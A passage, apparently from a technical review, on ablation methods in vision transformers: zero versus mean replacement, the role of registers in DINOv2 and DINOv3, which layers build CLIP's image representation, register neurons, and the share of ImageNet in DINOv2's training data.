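### Which images to average over

The effect of mean-ablation depends on the reference set. If the reference set contains only cats, the head that outputs 12 for cats and 8 for dogs has a mean of 12. Replacing its output with that mean gives dogs a score of 11, so the model classifies every image as a cat. The same happens whenever more than three quarters of the reference images show cats. The ablation removes the head's ability to tell the animals apart, as intended, but it also adds a constant that favors cats.

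The mean keeps whatever the reference images have in common. If a head separates animals from vehicles and the reference set consists of dog photographs, mean-ablation leaves the "animal" signal in place. A test on dog breeds would then show no loss, and one could wrongly infer that the head carries no information about animals. An average over all of ImageNet, which Gandelsman and colleagues used for CLIP, removes the difference between animals and vehicles but keeps what is typical of ImageNet photographs. Using the same mean to test sketches or satellite images would wrongly add a signal for ordinary photographs.

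The replacement mean can be computed separately for each position or across all positions. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position in the sentence. The equivalent for an image is a separate mean for each patch position, which preserves regularities such as sky near the top and any fixed position signal in the component's output. A single mean across all patches also removes these. The two methods could therefore give different results in a study of where a model stores location information. The choice doesn't matter for the class token, which occupies only one position.

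The number of reference images seems to matter much less. When Parodi and colleagues varied it from 100 to 5,000 in experiments on registers, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. All of these images came from ImageNet, so the experiments did not test other kinds of reference sets.

### Registers and the class token

Parodi and colleagues show most clearly that, in vision transformers, the choice of replacement can determine the result. They tested DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, each in the small and base sizes, at 224 by 224 pixels. They overwrote either the class token or all the registers after every block. An overwritten register cannot carry information about the image from one block to the next.

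They used four tasks:

- For classification, they trained a linear probe on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 10,000.
- For retrieval, the model had to match altered views of the same picture.
- For correspondence, it had to match patches that show the same point in two pictures. They used 2,000 artificially generated pairs, and also 12,234 pairs of real photographs from the SPair-71k dataset.
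- For segmentation, they used Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset with 21 classes including background.

Besides zeros, they tried three substitutes for the registers, with separate statistics for each layer. One was the mean over 5,000 ImageNet images, and another was noise with the same mean and variance. The third, shuffling, exchanged the registers among the images of a batch, independently at each layer, and is a form of resample ablation. The small models gave these results, with task scores in per cent:

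| Model | Registers replaced by | Classification | Correspondence (artificial pairs) | Segmentation | Patch similarity to intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | nothing | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 1.000 |
| DINOv2 with registers | zeros | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 0.605 |
| DINOv2 with registers | means | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 0.959 |
| DINOv2 with registers | matched noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 0.955 |
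| DINOv2 with registers | other images' registers | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3 | nothing | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| DINOv3 | zeros | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| DINOv3 | means | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| DINOv3 | matched noise | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| DINOv3 | other images' registers | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

Replacing the registers with any of the three plausible substitutes keeps every score within about one point of the intact model, whereas zeroing them cuts DINOv3's classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Zeroing alone would therefore make the registers look indispensable. The base models show the same pattern. DINOv3's classification accuracy falls from 73.3% to 36.8% with zeros and is 73.4% with each of the other substitutes. Retrieval adds little evidence, since zeroing the registers of the small DINOv2 lowers the retrieval score by only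 0.6 points, and Parodi and colleagues report the three substitutes only for the other tasks.

The last column of the table shows how much the substitutes changed the model's internal state, measured by the cosine similarity between each patch's final vector and the same vector in the intact model. In DINOv2 the similarity falls to about 0.95 or 0.96, so performance holds even though the patches change. In DINOv3 it stays at 0.998 or higher, which is weaker evidence that the substitutes disturbed the model. This suggests that the patches hardly respond to image-specific information in the registers.

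Replacement with zeros changed the model's attention patterns far more than replacement with means. Parodi and colleagues compared the patterns after each replacement with the intact model's, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. In the last layer of the small DINOv3, the divergence was 0.177 with zeros and 0.001 with means. In the small DINOv2, it was 0.144 with zeros and 0.005 with means. With zeros, the divergence was 0 in the first layer and grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if the damage cascades.

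Zeroing tokens does not always cause such damage. When Parodi and colleagues zeroed four randomly chosen patch tokens instead of the four registers, classification fell by at most 1 point in the small models and 2.3 points in the base models. Registers differ from ordinary patches in how much attention they receive. In the last layer, 17.9% of the class token's attention goes to the registers in the small DINOv2, and 29.1% in the small DINOv3.

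*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already offered an explanation. Sun and colleagues found that a few values in a transformer's residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the typical one and stay almost constant from input to input. Tokens that hold these values attract attention and add nearly the same vector each time, so they work like a fixed bias. In the largest DINOv2 with registers, the values occur only in one particular register. Sun and colleagues replaced all registers after every layer with their means over 10,000 ImageNet training images. ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.7% in the small model, from 84.8% to 85.0% in the base model and from 86.3% to 86.2% in the large one, and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. The finding therefore also holds for the two sizes above small and base.

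So these tasks require register-like activations in the register positions, but those activations don't have to come from the particular image. Parodi and colleagues could still decode class information from individual registers. The tasks they tested don't require that information, so what a probe can decode from a component is not reliable evidence of the component's function.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict this. Mean-ablating one register at layer 8 of the small DINOv2 with registers lowered the cosine similarity of the model's representation by only about 0.01, but mean-ablating two lowered it by about 0.50. They infer that the model can do without one register but no more. However, when Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers after every block, the similarity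 stayed near 0.96.

The two experiments probably computed their means differently. Varma and colleagues do not specify what they averaged over, so this is a guess. If they pooled the four registers into one mean, the result would resemble none of them, especially if one register holds the extreme values, as in the largest model. Parodi and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both describe their averaging, and they agree with each other. They also measured task performance, whereas Varma and colleagues measured similarity, which can change without reducing accuracy.

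The class token behaves differently. When Parodi and colleagues replaced it with its mean, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, as it did with zeros. They conclude that its content is specific to the image. That is surely true, but the result was almost inevitable. The class token is also replaced after the last block, before the probe reads it, so the probe receives the same vector for every image and can only score at chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes.

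Tasks that read the patch tokens are a better test of whether the rest of the network relies on the class token. Zeroing the class token of the small DINOv2 without registers lowers segmentation from 70.8% to 33.7%. With registers, segmentation drops by less than one point. Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers keep the patches from depending on the class token. But the large drop was measured by zeroing, which by their own argument may overstate the dependence. In a model without registers, the class token may supply some of the constant bias that registers supply elsewhere. Measuring segmentation after replacing the class token with its mean would test this.

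Parodi and colleagues limit their claims to the features of frozen models. Fine-tuning, learning from a few examples or generating images might depend on the exact content of the registers. They also point out that replacing registers at a single layer could reveal dependencies that replacing them at every layer does not.

### From tokens to heads and layers

Overwriting a token erases its whole state, including everything that earlier heads and MLPs wrote there, whereas ablating a head removes only one update. Layer normalisation also turns a state of all zeros into the learned constant $\beta$, so the next sublayer receives the same input from all four registers, and their keys lose whatever used to attract attention. Setting one head's output to zero has a less drastic effect, and how misleading it is depends mainly on the size of the head's mean output.

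Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, come closest to a direct comparison of replacement values inside a vision transformer's attention. In a ViT-B/16 with an ImageNet classifier, they replaced randomly chosen numbers in the heads' outputs, before the output matrix. On 1,000 images, the intact model scored 80.3%. With half of the numbers replaced, it scored 48.7% with either zeros or means, and 47.7% with each number's most frequent value. These differences are well within the variation between random selections. The model did worse, at 39.3%, when the replacements were the values it produced on images of random pixels.

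The likely reason is that most of these numbers vary symmetrically around zero, so their means are close to zero. Pochinkov and colleagues show this for the language model RoBERTa, but they also found a minority that do not follow this pattern. These exceptions have little effect on the result when half the network is selected at random. The experiment therefore suggests that zero and the mean are often interchangeable inside attention, but the choice could still be decisive for single heads. This is plausibly true of a head that gives most of its attention to a register, because its output should be nearly constant.

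The problem of missing constants occurs in CLIP. In a ViT-L, Sun and colleagues set the two largest numbers in the residual stream to zero at layer 13, where such extreme values first appear. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped significantly, but setting the same two numbers to their means had a negligible effect. Any component that writes these numbers would presumably look indispensable under zero-ablation for the same reason.

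Ordinary mean-ablation might not solve this, because the extreme values appear at different patches in different images. Sun and colleagues located them in each image before replacing them. Averaging at each patch position would spread the large value across the grid, leaving too little of it at any one patch. Resample ablation would keep the value at full size but could put it on the wrong patch.

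No study appears to compare all these replacements for single heads or whole layers of CLIP or the DINO models. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced CLIP's sublayers with means, while Viespoli and Nanni deleted parts of DeiT, which amounts to replacing them with zeros, so their results are not directly comparable. The register experiments are also difficult to extend to other model families. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) could examine DINO, OpenCLIP and DeiT III only without registers, because they had no access to versions with them.

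If replacing a head or layer's output with zeros has a large effect but replacing it with its mean has a small one, this suggests that the model relies on a constant in that output. If both effects are large, the model may need the component's information about the image, or the mean may itself be disruptive. Testing an optimal constant can help distinguish between these explanations. Comparing zeros with means takes little computation, since one pass over the reference images gives the means for every component. There is little reason to prefer zeros even when the goal is a faster model, because a constant that replaces a head's output can be added to the sublayer's bias, so the head needs no computation.

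## Which layers build CLIP's image representation?

The usual answer is the last four attention sublayers. It comes from Gandelsman and colleagues, who in 2023 tested three OpenCLIP models (ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14) trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of more than two billion captioned images. Using the decomposition derived earlier, they replaced some of the sublayers' terms with their means over the ImageNet validation images and measured zero-shot accuracy.

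### Direct effects, sublayer by sublayer

Replacing the terms of all the MLPs at once reduced accuracy only slightly, from 70.22% to 67.04% in ViT-B/16, from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14 and from 77.95% to 76.30% in ViT-H/14.

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the term of the first attention sublayer, then those of the first two, and so on up the network. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four attention sublayers, then dropped drastically. Four sublayers are a third of the attention sublayers in ViT-B/16, a sixth in ViT-L/14 and an eighth in ViT-H/14.

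This kind of cumulative test shows that the early terms are unnecessary as long as the late ones are present. It doesn't show how well the late ones work alone, because the MLP terms are still there. Another experiment in the same paper comes close to testing that. In ViT-L/14, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced every term with its mean except those of the 64 heads in the last four layers. They also restricted each remaining head's contribution, a vector of 768 numbers, to a 60-dimensional subspace. The model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was still 72.77%, against 75.25% when intact. So 64 of the 384 heads supply nearly everything that this task needs from the final sum.

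*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), which studies how CLIP confuses objects with their usual backgrounds, repeats the layer test on the same model family and adds the smaller ViT-B/32. It takes the means over a batch of images instead of the whole validation set. It also replaces the terms of all the attention sublayers together. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

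| Model | Intact (2023) | All MLP terms replaced (2023) | Intact (2025) | All MLP terms replaced (2025) | All attention terms replaced (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | – | – | 65.63 | 64.52 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 68.58 | 67.73 | 0.13 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.01 | 73.22 | 0.05 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.40 | 75.36 | 0.03 |

The two studies agree on the pattern. They differ most on ViT-B/16, where ablating the MLP terms lowers the score by 3.2 points in one and 0.9 in the other. The intact models' scores also differ, so the set-ups were not identical, and the size of the MLP effect is uncertain by a couple of points.

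In the last column, removing the attention terms reduces accuracy to chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes. But the replacement puts the same constant into every image vector, and this constant may place one class ahead on nearly every image regardless of what the MLP terms add. The result shows that the MLP terms are too weak to change the winning class, but they could still contain some class information. A linear probe trained on the MLP terms alone would test this better.

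"Negligible" also has a narrow meaning here. In their later paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues describe the direct effects of CLIP's MLPs as close to constant, and mean-ablation preserves constants. Ablating an MLP this way can therefore leave accuracy unchanged even if the MLP adds a large vector. The test also used only ordinary ImageNet photographs, sorted into 1,000 classes. No one has tested whether the MLP terms vary more on sketches or scanned documents, or matter more for counting objects.

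The neuron paper extends the attention result to a model with different training data, OpenAI's own ViT-B/32. There the largest direct effects come from layers 9 to 11. (These papers count layers from 0, so layer 11 is the last of 12, and this section follows them.)

### Why the other layers are still needed

In a hypothetical ViT-B/16 where the class token joins only after the first eight of its twelve blocks, those eight blocks process only patches. They never write to the class token, so their direct effects are exactly zero, and replacing those effects with their means changes nothing. But without these blocks, the last four would have to recognise a dog from barely processed patches of colour.

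CLIP's class token is present from the start, but its situation is similar. The experiments above changed only the terms in the final sum, so the last four attention sublayers received the same input as in the intact model. The experiments show that early sublayers write little to the class token that both remains at the end and helps classify the image.

Gandelsman and colleagues also report where the attention sublayers get their content, which can come from the class token itself as well as from the patches. When they replaced everything the heads took from the class token with its mean, ViT-L/14's accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.38%, and the other two models lost about one point each. So nearly all the useful content comes from the patch positions. Every earlier attention sublayer and MLP has already processed those positions, and that processing is the place to look for contributions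 that direct effects miss.

The original paper lists indirect effects among the things it did not study. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* infers from its own table that the MLPs "serve primarily to normalize and rescale features" and contribute no new semantic content. The table can't support this, because it contains only direct effects. It would show the same numbers if an MLP turned "fur, ear, snout" into "dog" at the patch tokens and a late attention head then collected the result.

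### What neurons send through later attention

The second-order effects introduced earlier capture this kind of contribution, in which an MLP's neurons write to the tokens and later attention heads carry the result directly to the output. In the formula for a neuron's effect, each later head contributes one fixed direction in CLIP's shared space, and the image determines only how much of that direction is added. This amount is large when the neuron is active on patches that the head attends to.

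Gandelsman and colleagues measured these second-order effects in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 3,072 neurons in each MLP. They computed each neuron's mean effect over about 5,000 ImageNet training images. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the second-order effects of all the layer's neurons with those means and measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation set.

Layers 8 to 10 produced the largest drops. They come just before the attention sublayers with the largest direct effects, or overlap with them. This suggests that MLPs in moderately late layers write content at the patches, and the attention sublayers after them move it to the class token. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the ViT-B/32 followed the same trends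 as on photographs.

The pattern follows partly from the definition, though. Neurons in layer 11 have no attention sublayer after them, so their second-order effect is always zero. A neuron in layer 2 presumably affects the representation mostly through longer paths, which the measure leaves out. Concluding that it hardly matters because its second-order effect is small would repeat the mistake of judging importance by direct effects alone.

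For layer 9 of ViT-B/32, the paper compares the second-order effect with the total effect:

| What the experiment replaces for all neurons of layer 9 | Accuracy afterwards | Share of the effect's variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Activations in the running model (total effect) | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Replacing the activations in the running model leaves accuracy 22.7 points higher than ablating only the second-order effect, even though it affects every route from these neurons to the output, including those the second-order effect covers.

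Gandelsman and colleagues' explanation, self-repair, is plausible, but the two ablations also differ in another way. Ablating neurons in the running model sets each activation to its average for that token position, but the later heads still distribute their attention according to the image, so a neuron's contribution through those heads can vary a little between images. Replacing the second-order effect with its mean removes this variation too. Separating the two explanations would require recording how the later layers' direct effects change after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did.

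#### Few images, one direction

Gandelsman and colleagues estimate that a single neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. This helps explain why removing a single neuron barely changes average accuracy. When they replaced each neuron's second-order effect with its mean on only the 100 images where that effect was largest, accuracy dropped significantly. It hardly changed when they instead replaced the effect on all images except those where it was large. The important images differ from neuron to neuron, so together the neurons of a layer can cover the whole dataset.

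The effects are simpler than the formula would allow. A neuron in layer 9 passes through 24 later heads, 12 in each of the two remaining layers, and could in principle write in 24 directions, in proportions that change from image to image. In practice, one direction is enough. The paper approximates each effect as

$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\, r_n + b_n$$

where $r_n$ is a fixed direction, $x_n(I)$ a number that depends on the image and $b_n$ the mean effect. Substituting this approximation for all the neurons in a layer at once caused a negligible drop in accuracy. The first direction accounts for only about half of the variance in layer 9, so the other half evidently has little to do with telling ImageNet classes apart.

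A fixed direction in the shared space can be compared with text. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each $r_n$ by a weighted sum of text vectors. With 128 descriptions per neuron, the layer's accuracy came close to the original. Most of the neurons they show combine several concepts. One neuron in layer 9 has "snowy" and "frost" among its top words. Another has "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet" and responds to pictures of both boats and cars.

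The paper tests whether these labels reflect how the intact model behaves by using them to predict its mistakes. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, the researchers picked the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that pointed most strongly along the difference between the two class texts, and collected words that those neurons share with the wrong class. A language model used the words to describe scenes with a dog, and an image generator drew the scenes. Out of 100 dog pictures made with these second-order words, CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 as deer. The figure was 6.3 with words from the neurons' total effects and 0.3 with words from random neurons. The other four pairs gave lower rates, between 5.3 and 8.0, but the second-order words did best each time. CLIP's answers therefore depend on semantic content in these neurons, even though the neurons' direct effects are close to constant.

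The neurons also carry class information at the right place in the image. Averaging the activations of the 200 neurons closest to a class name gives a map of where the object is, before later heads move the information. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, these maps reached 59.0% mIoU, against 58.1% for maps from the heads' direct contributions. The neurons' maps cover more of the object than the heads' maps, which tend to highlight single distinctive parts.

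### Register neurons

Some neurons matter a lot even though they carry no content the task needs. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found such neurons while looking for the origin of high-norm tokens, a few patch tokens whose vectors become far longer than the rest. These tokens tend to fall on uniform background, where the patch contains little information, and they attract much of the class token's attention.

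In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear right after the MLP of layer 6. Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations of that MLP's neurons over 1,000 images and found that fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the largest outlier. The same neurons were active at all the other outliers and nearly inactive elsewhere. In DINOv2's ViT-L/14, the outliers appear after the MLP of layer 17, and fewer than 25 neurons show this pattern.

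To find these "register neurons" automatically, the method marks every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold. It then averages each neuron's activation over the marked patches, in the layers up to the point where outliers form, and keeps the neurons with the highest averages. Jiang and colleagues kept 10 in OpenCLIP, from layers 0 to 5, and 45 in DINOv2. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, object that the procedure is heuristic and needs settings chosen separately for each architecture. The thresholds support this, since they were 75 for one model and 150 for the other, and the number of register neurons identified depends partly on the cutoffs chosen.

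The causal evidence for register neurons is better than the rule used to select them. Jiang and colleagues took the highest activation of each register neuron, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero at all other positions. In both models, the high norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. In OpenCLIP, the outliers did not move when they did the same with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, even when they gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. The particular vector that a register neuron writes therefore creates the outlier. These vectors have very large entries in a few fixed dimensions, which fits the extreme values that Sun and colleagues found in the residual stream.

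#### Moving the outliers out of the image

Jiang and colleagues also move the register neurons' activations to an extra token that starts at zero and doesn't represent any image patch. This gives a trained model a register without retraining.

| Model | Task | Intact | Outliers moved to an extra token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet | 76.4% | 76.4% |
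| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Segmentation, ADE20k | 40.2 mIoU | 40.3 mIoU |
| OpenCLIP | Object discovery, VOC 2007 | 30.8% | 30.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Linear probe, ImageNet | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Segmentation, ADE20k | 48.2 mIoU | 49.1 mIoU |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Object discovery, VOC 2007 | 32.2% | 53.8% |

Object discovery means finding the main object without labels by comparing patch vectors, and the score is the share of images in which the predicted box is correct. Outlier patches badly disrupt this comparison in DINOv2, and moving them closes most of the gap to a DINOv2 trained with registers, which scores 56.2%. Moving the outliers makes almost no difference to object discovery in OpenCLIP, and it doesn't affect classification in either model.

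When Jiang and colleagues set the ten register neurons in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, zero-shot accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. This 15.7-point drop is about five times the drop Gandelsman and colleagues measured when they ablated the direct effects of all the MLPs in a ViT-B/16.

The comparison is not quite fair, because one experiment used zeros and the other means. Jiang and colleagues supply the missing check. They kept the neurons at zero but gave every attention head one additional key $k'$ and value $v'$:

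$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \;\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

Both are constants, the extra token's average key and value over 1,000 images, so each head can still attend to a position that returns the same vector for every image. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and the high-norm tokens disappeared from all layers. For this task, OpenCLIP therefore needs only a constant from these neurons. This agrees with what Parodi and colleagues found when they replaced DINO's registers with means. Jiang and colleagues report zeroing only for OpenCLIP, so the loss it would cause in DINOv2 is unknown.

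The early MLPs are evidently indispensable for at least one reason that neither direct nor second-order effects would reveal. Register neurons act at the patch tokens, so their direct effect at the class token is small. They act largely by changing where later heads attend, but second-order effects are calculated with attention held fixed. The 15.7 points don't measure how much semantic content these neurons hold.

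The extra token contains information about the image. In DINOv2, a linear probe on it reaches 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 85.6% for the class token and 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image. Hong and colleagues argue that such tokens hold smooth, scene-level information, such as lighting and coarse layout. Their main evidence is that, after a change of coordinates, the numbers in a register vector vary more smoothly from one dimension to the next than those in the class token or the average patch. This property correlates only moderately with the smoothness of the image itself, so the argument is suggestive at best. Since a constant restores CLIP's accuracy in full, zero-shot classification uses little or none of the information in the token.

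A patch that becomes an outlier loses its own local content, so the neurons can be used to erase the content of chosen patches. CLIP often misclassifies an object that has another object's name written on it. Jiang and colleagues located the writing with text-recognition software and moved the outliers onto those patches in OpenAI's CLIP. The success rate of attacks that use such writing fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as after painting over the writing in the image (7.6%). This shows that later layers need those patches to read the word, but not which heads read it. The experiments on heads tied to a property address that question.

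### CLIP-style encoders with a different output

The layer results so far come from models in which a class token runs through the whole network. CLIP's convolutional versions have no class token. They process the image with convolutions, then pool the positions into one vector with a single attention layer. A non-linear function follows each residual addition, so the output is not a sum of one term per layer. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* therefore cannot measure what early layers contribute, but it measures how the last layer's neurons contribute to the output through each pooling head.

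Again, only a small share of the neuron-head pairs is important. In a model with 70.7% zero-shot accuracy, keeping a fixed 20% of the pairs and replacing the rest with their means lowers accuracy by about 5 points. Importance is less concentrated among whole neurons. Keeping the top 10% of neurons gives an accuracy nearly 38 points lower than keeping the top 10% of pairs. The paper also reports that one direction describes each pair with no loss of accuracy. This follows from the algebra, since a single neuron passing through a single head always writes along the same row of a weight matrix. The result for a neuron's combined effect through all the heads is more informative. One direction per neuron gives 66.9% accuracy and four give 70.0%, whereas in the ViT-B/32 one direction was practically enough.

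SigLIP 2 is a vision transformer but has no class token either. As *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains, a pooling head with a learned query attends to the final patch tokens and produces the image vector from them. This changes what a direct effect is. Let $\beta_i$ be the pooling head's attention weight for patch $i$, $W$ its combined value and output matrix, and $u_{\ell,i}$ the update that sublayer $\ell$ adds at patch $i$. With the attention weights and normalisation held fixed, and leaving aside any non-linear step after the pooling, the contribution of the sublayer would be

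$$\sum_i \beta_i\, W\, u_{\ell,i}$$

summed over the pooling heads. An MLP's work at the patches would now count as its own direct effect, whereas in CLIP it counts towards the attention head that later carries it to the class token. The dominance of late attention in CLIP may thus be partly a consequence of reading the answer from a class token. One would expect MLPs to do better in the same test on SigLIP 2, even if the two models computed their features in much the same way.

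As of October 2026, there appears to be no published layer ablation of SigLIP 2. The decomposition is still being applied to older models. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses it on a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, one of the architectures that Gandelsman and colleagues used. The closest evidence for SigLIP 2 comes from *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), a study of models that learn from text and images together, which trained a linear probe on each of the encoder's layers. ImageNet accuracy rose steadily from 12.8% at layer 0 to 86.3% at layer 26, while pictures reconstructed from the layers became less faithful to the original. Class information in SigLIP 2 therefore becomes readable gradually over the whole depth, but only an ablation could show which layers' updates the final image vector depends on.

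## Do self-supervised and supervised models spread their content over layers in the same way?

Some self-supervised models spread their content over layers much as supervised models do, but others don't, so training without labels doesn't explain the difference. In 2024, Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the same layer-by-layer ablation on six models. DINO, which was trained without labels, lost accuracy slowly, much like three supervised models. Its successor, DINOv2, lost accuracy almost immediately, as did CLIP.

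### Six models, from the last layer backwards

The experiment uses the decomposition described earlier, so it changes only what each layer adds directly to the final representation. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the last layer's contribution with its mean over the dataset, then the contributions of the last two layers, and so on back to the first. They measured ImageNet accuracy after each step. They evidently count each sublayer as a layer, which gives a ViT-B 24 layers.

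| Model | Training images | Training signal | Accuracy as layers go, last one first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | class labels | gradual decline |
| Swin Base | ImageNet | class labels | gradual decline |
| MaxViT Small | ImageNet | class labels | almost flat for the last four layers, then gradual decline |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | self-distillation | gradual decline |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | LVD-142M | self-distillation, masked patches | zero after a few layers |
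| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | part of LAION-2B | captions | zero after a few layers |

The four models in the upper rows reach zero only after more than half of their layers have lost their contributions. In DeiT and DINO, that is more than 12 sublayers, or six blocks. ("Zero" must mean roughly chance, which is 0.1%.)

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models trained on ImageNet store useful features redundantly across layers. They add that larger models with more layers, such as MaxViT, show more redundancy, and that the first few layers of every model contribute little to the output. The last point is probably right, but this experiment can't establish it, because accuracy is already zero by the time the procedure reaches the first layers. The curves show only that the first layers cannot classify images on their own.

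### Why the order of removal matters

Gandelsman and colleagues had gone through CLIP in the opposite direction, from the first attention sublayer upwards. The two orders test different things, as the equations for a plain vision transformer show. As before, $z_{k,0}$ is the class token's state after block $k$, $u_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the updates from the attention sublayer and MLP of block $\ell$, and $P$ maps the final state to the representation. A bar marks a mean over images, and the normalisation scale stays fixed. Replacing everything after block $k$ gives

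$$M_{\text{from last}}(I) = P z_{k,0}(I) + \sum_{\ell=k+1}^{L} P(\bar u_\ell + \bar m_\ell)$$

and replacing everything up to block $k$ gives

$$M_{\text{from first}}(I) = M(I) - P\left(z_{k,0}(I) - \bar z_{k,0}\right)$$

The sum in the first equation is a constant, so ablating from the last layer is the same as taking the class token after block $k$, adding a fixed vector and passing the result to the final readout. This tests whether the early layers are enough on their own, and so whether the late ones are needed. The second equation removes exactly the part of the first that varies between images. Ablating from the first layer tests whether the late layers are enough.

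Four hypothetical models have 12 blocks each, and each classifies every image correctly as long as its readout receives the class information. The table lists the block whose removal makes each model's accuracy collapse.

| Where the class information enters the final sum | Removing from the first block | Removing from the last block |
|---|---|---|
| block 12 only | block 12 | block 12 |
| a full copy in each of blocks 4, 8 and 12 | block 12 | block 4 |
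| block 4 only | block 4 | block 4 |
| half in block 4 and half in block 12, both needed | block 4 | block 12 |

Identifying redundancy requires removing blocks in both orders. Removing them only from the first upwards cannot distinguish the model with three copies from the one that writes everything in block 12. Removing them only from the last backwards makes the model with three copies look like one whose last eight blocks add nothing useful.

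Gandelsman and colleagues found that CLIP's early attention terms are dispensable as long as the late ones remain, and Balasubramanian and colleagues found that accuracy collapses without the late ones. CLIP's late layers are therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for this task, at least in their direct effects. The two experiments are not exact opposites, because the first left the MLP terms in place. For the other five models, Balasubramanian and colleagues report only the backward order.

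If a model had full copies of the class information in several layers, its accuracy would hold until the last copy was removed, then collapse. MaxViT's first four steps look like this. A gradual decline means that each further layer removed was necessary for some of the images. This fits a model that builds up its answer over many layers at least as well as one that stores the answer repeatedly. For example, easy images may be recognisable by block 6 and difficult ones only by block 11. "Spread over layers" is therefore a safer description of DeiT and DINO than "redundant", although Balasubramanian and colleagues find separate evidence of some redundancy in these models, where many components respond to the same feature.

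An early collapse has several possible causes. The class token's state at block 8 may contain no class information, or only information that the final readout can't use yet. The constant from the replaced layers may also be so large that the model predicts the same class for every image. These cases look the same when the final readout is kept in place.

### How much ImageNet is in DINOv2's training set?

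The redundancy explanation divides the models into those trained on ImageNet and those not, and places DINOv2 in the second group. This is hard to reconcile with how Oquab and colleagues assembled LVD-142M, the 142 million images used to train DINOv2.

They started with curated datasets and a large pool of images from the web. They included some curated datasets whole and used others as queries, taking from the pool the pictures most similar to each query image. ImageNet enters in three ways:

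| Source | How it entered | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k | included whole | 14,197,086 |
| ImageNet-22k | 4 nearest web images for each picture | 56,788,344 |
| ImageNet-1K training set | 32 nearest web images for each picture | 40,997,344 |
| all other sources | mostly web images similar to smaller datasets | 30,126,612 |

ImageNet-22k contains about 14 million photographs and covers the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the set used in these accuracy tests. The three ImageNet rows add up to about 112 million images, or 79% of LVD-142M. Oquab and colleagues say they chose the larger number of neighbours for ImageNet-1K to make this retrieval a core part of the dataset. The network that measured similarity was also trained on ImageNet-22k. They removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images, so DINOv2 shouldn't have seen the test images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation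 Learning* (2025) describes LVD-142M as closely aligned with the classic vision benchmarks.

So DINOv2's training set contains ImageNet pictures and consists mostly of pictures that resemble them. If training on ImageNet pictures caused the gradual decline, DINOv2 should show it too.

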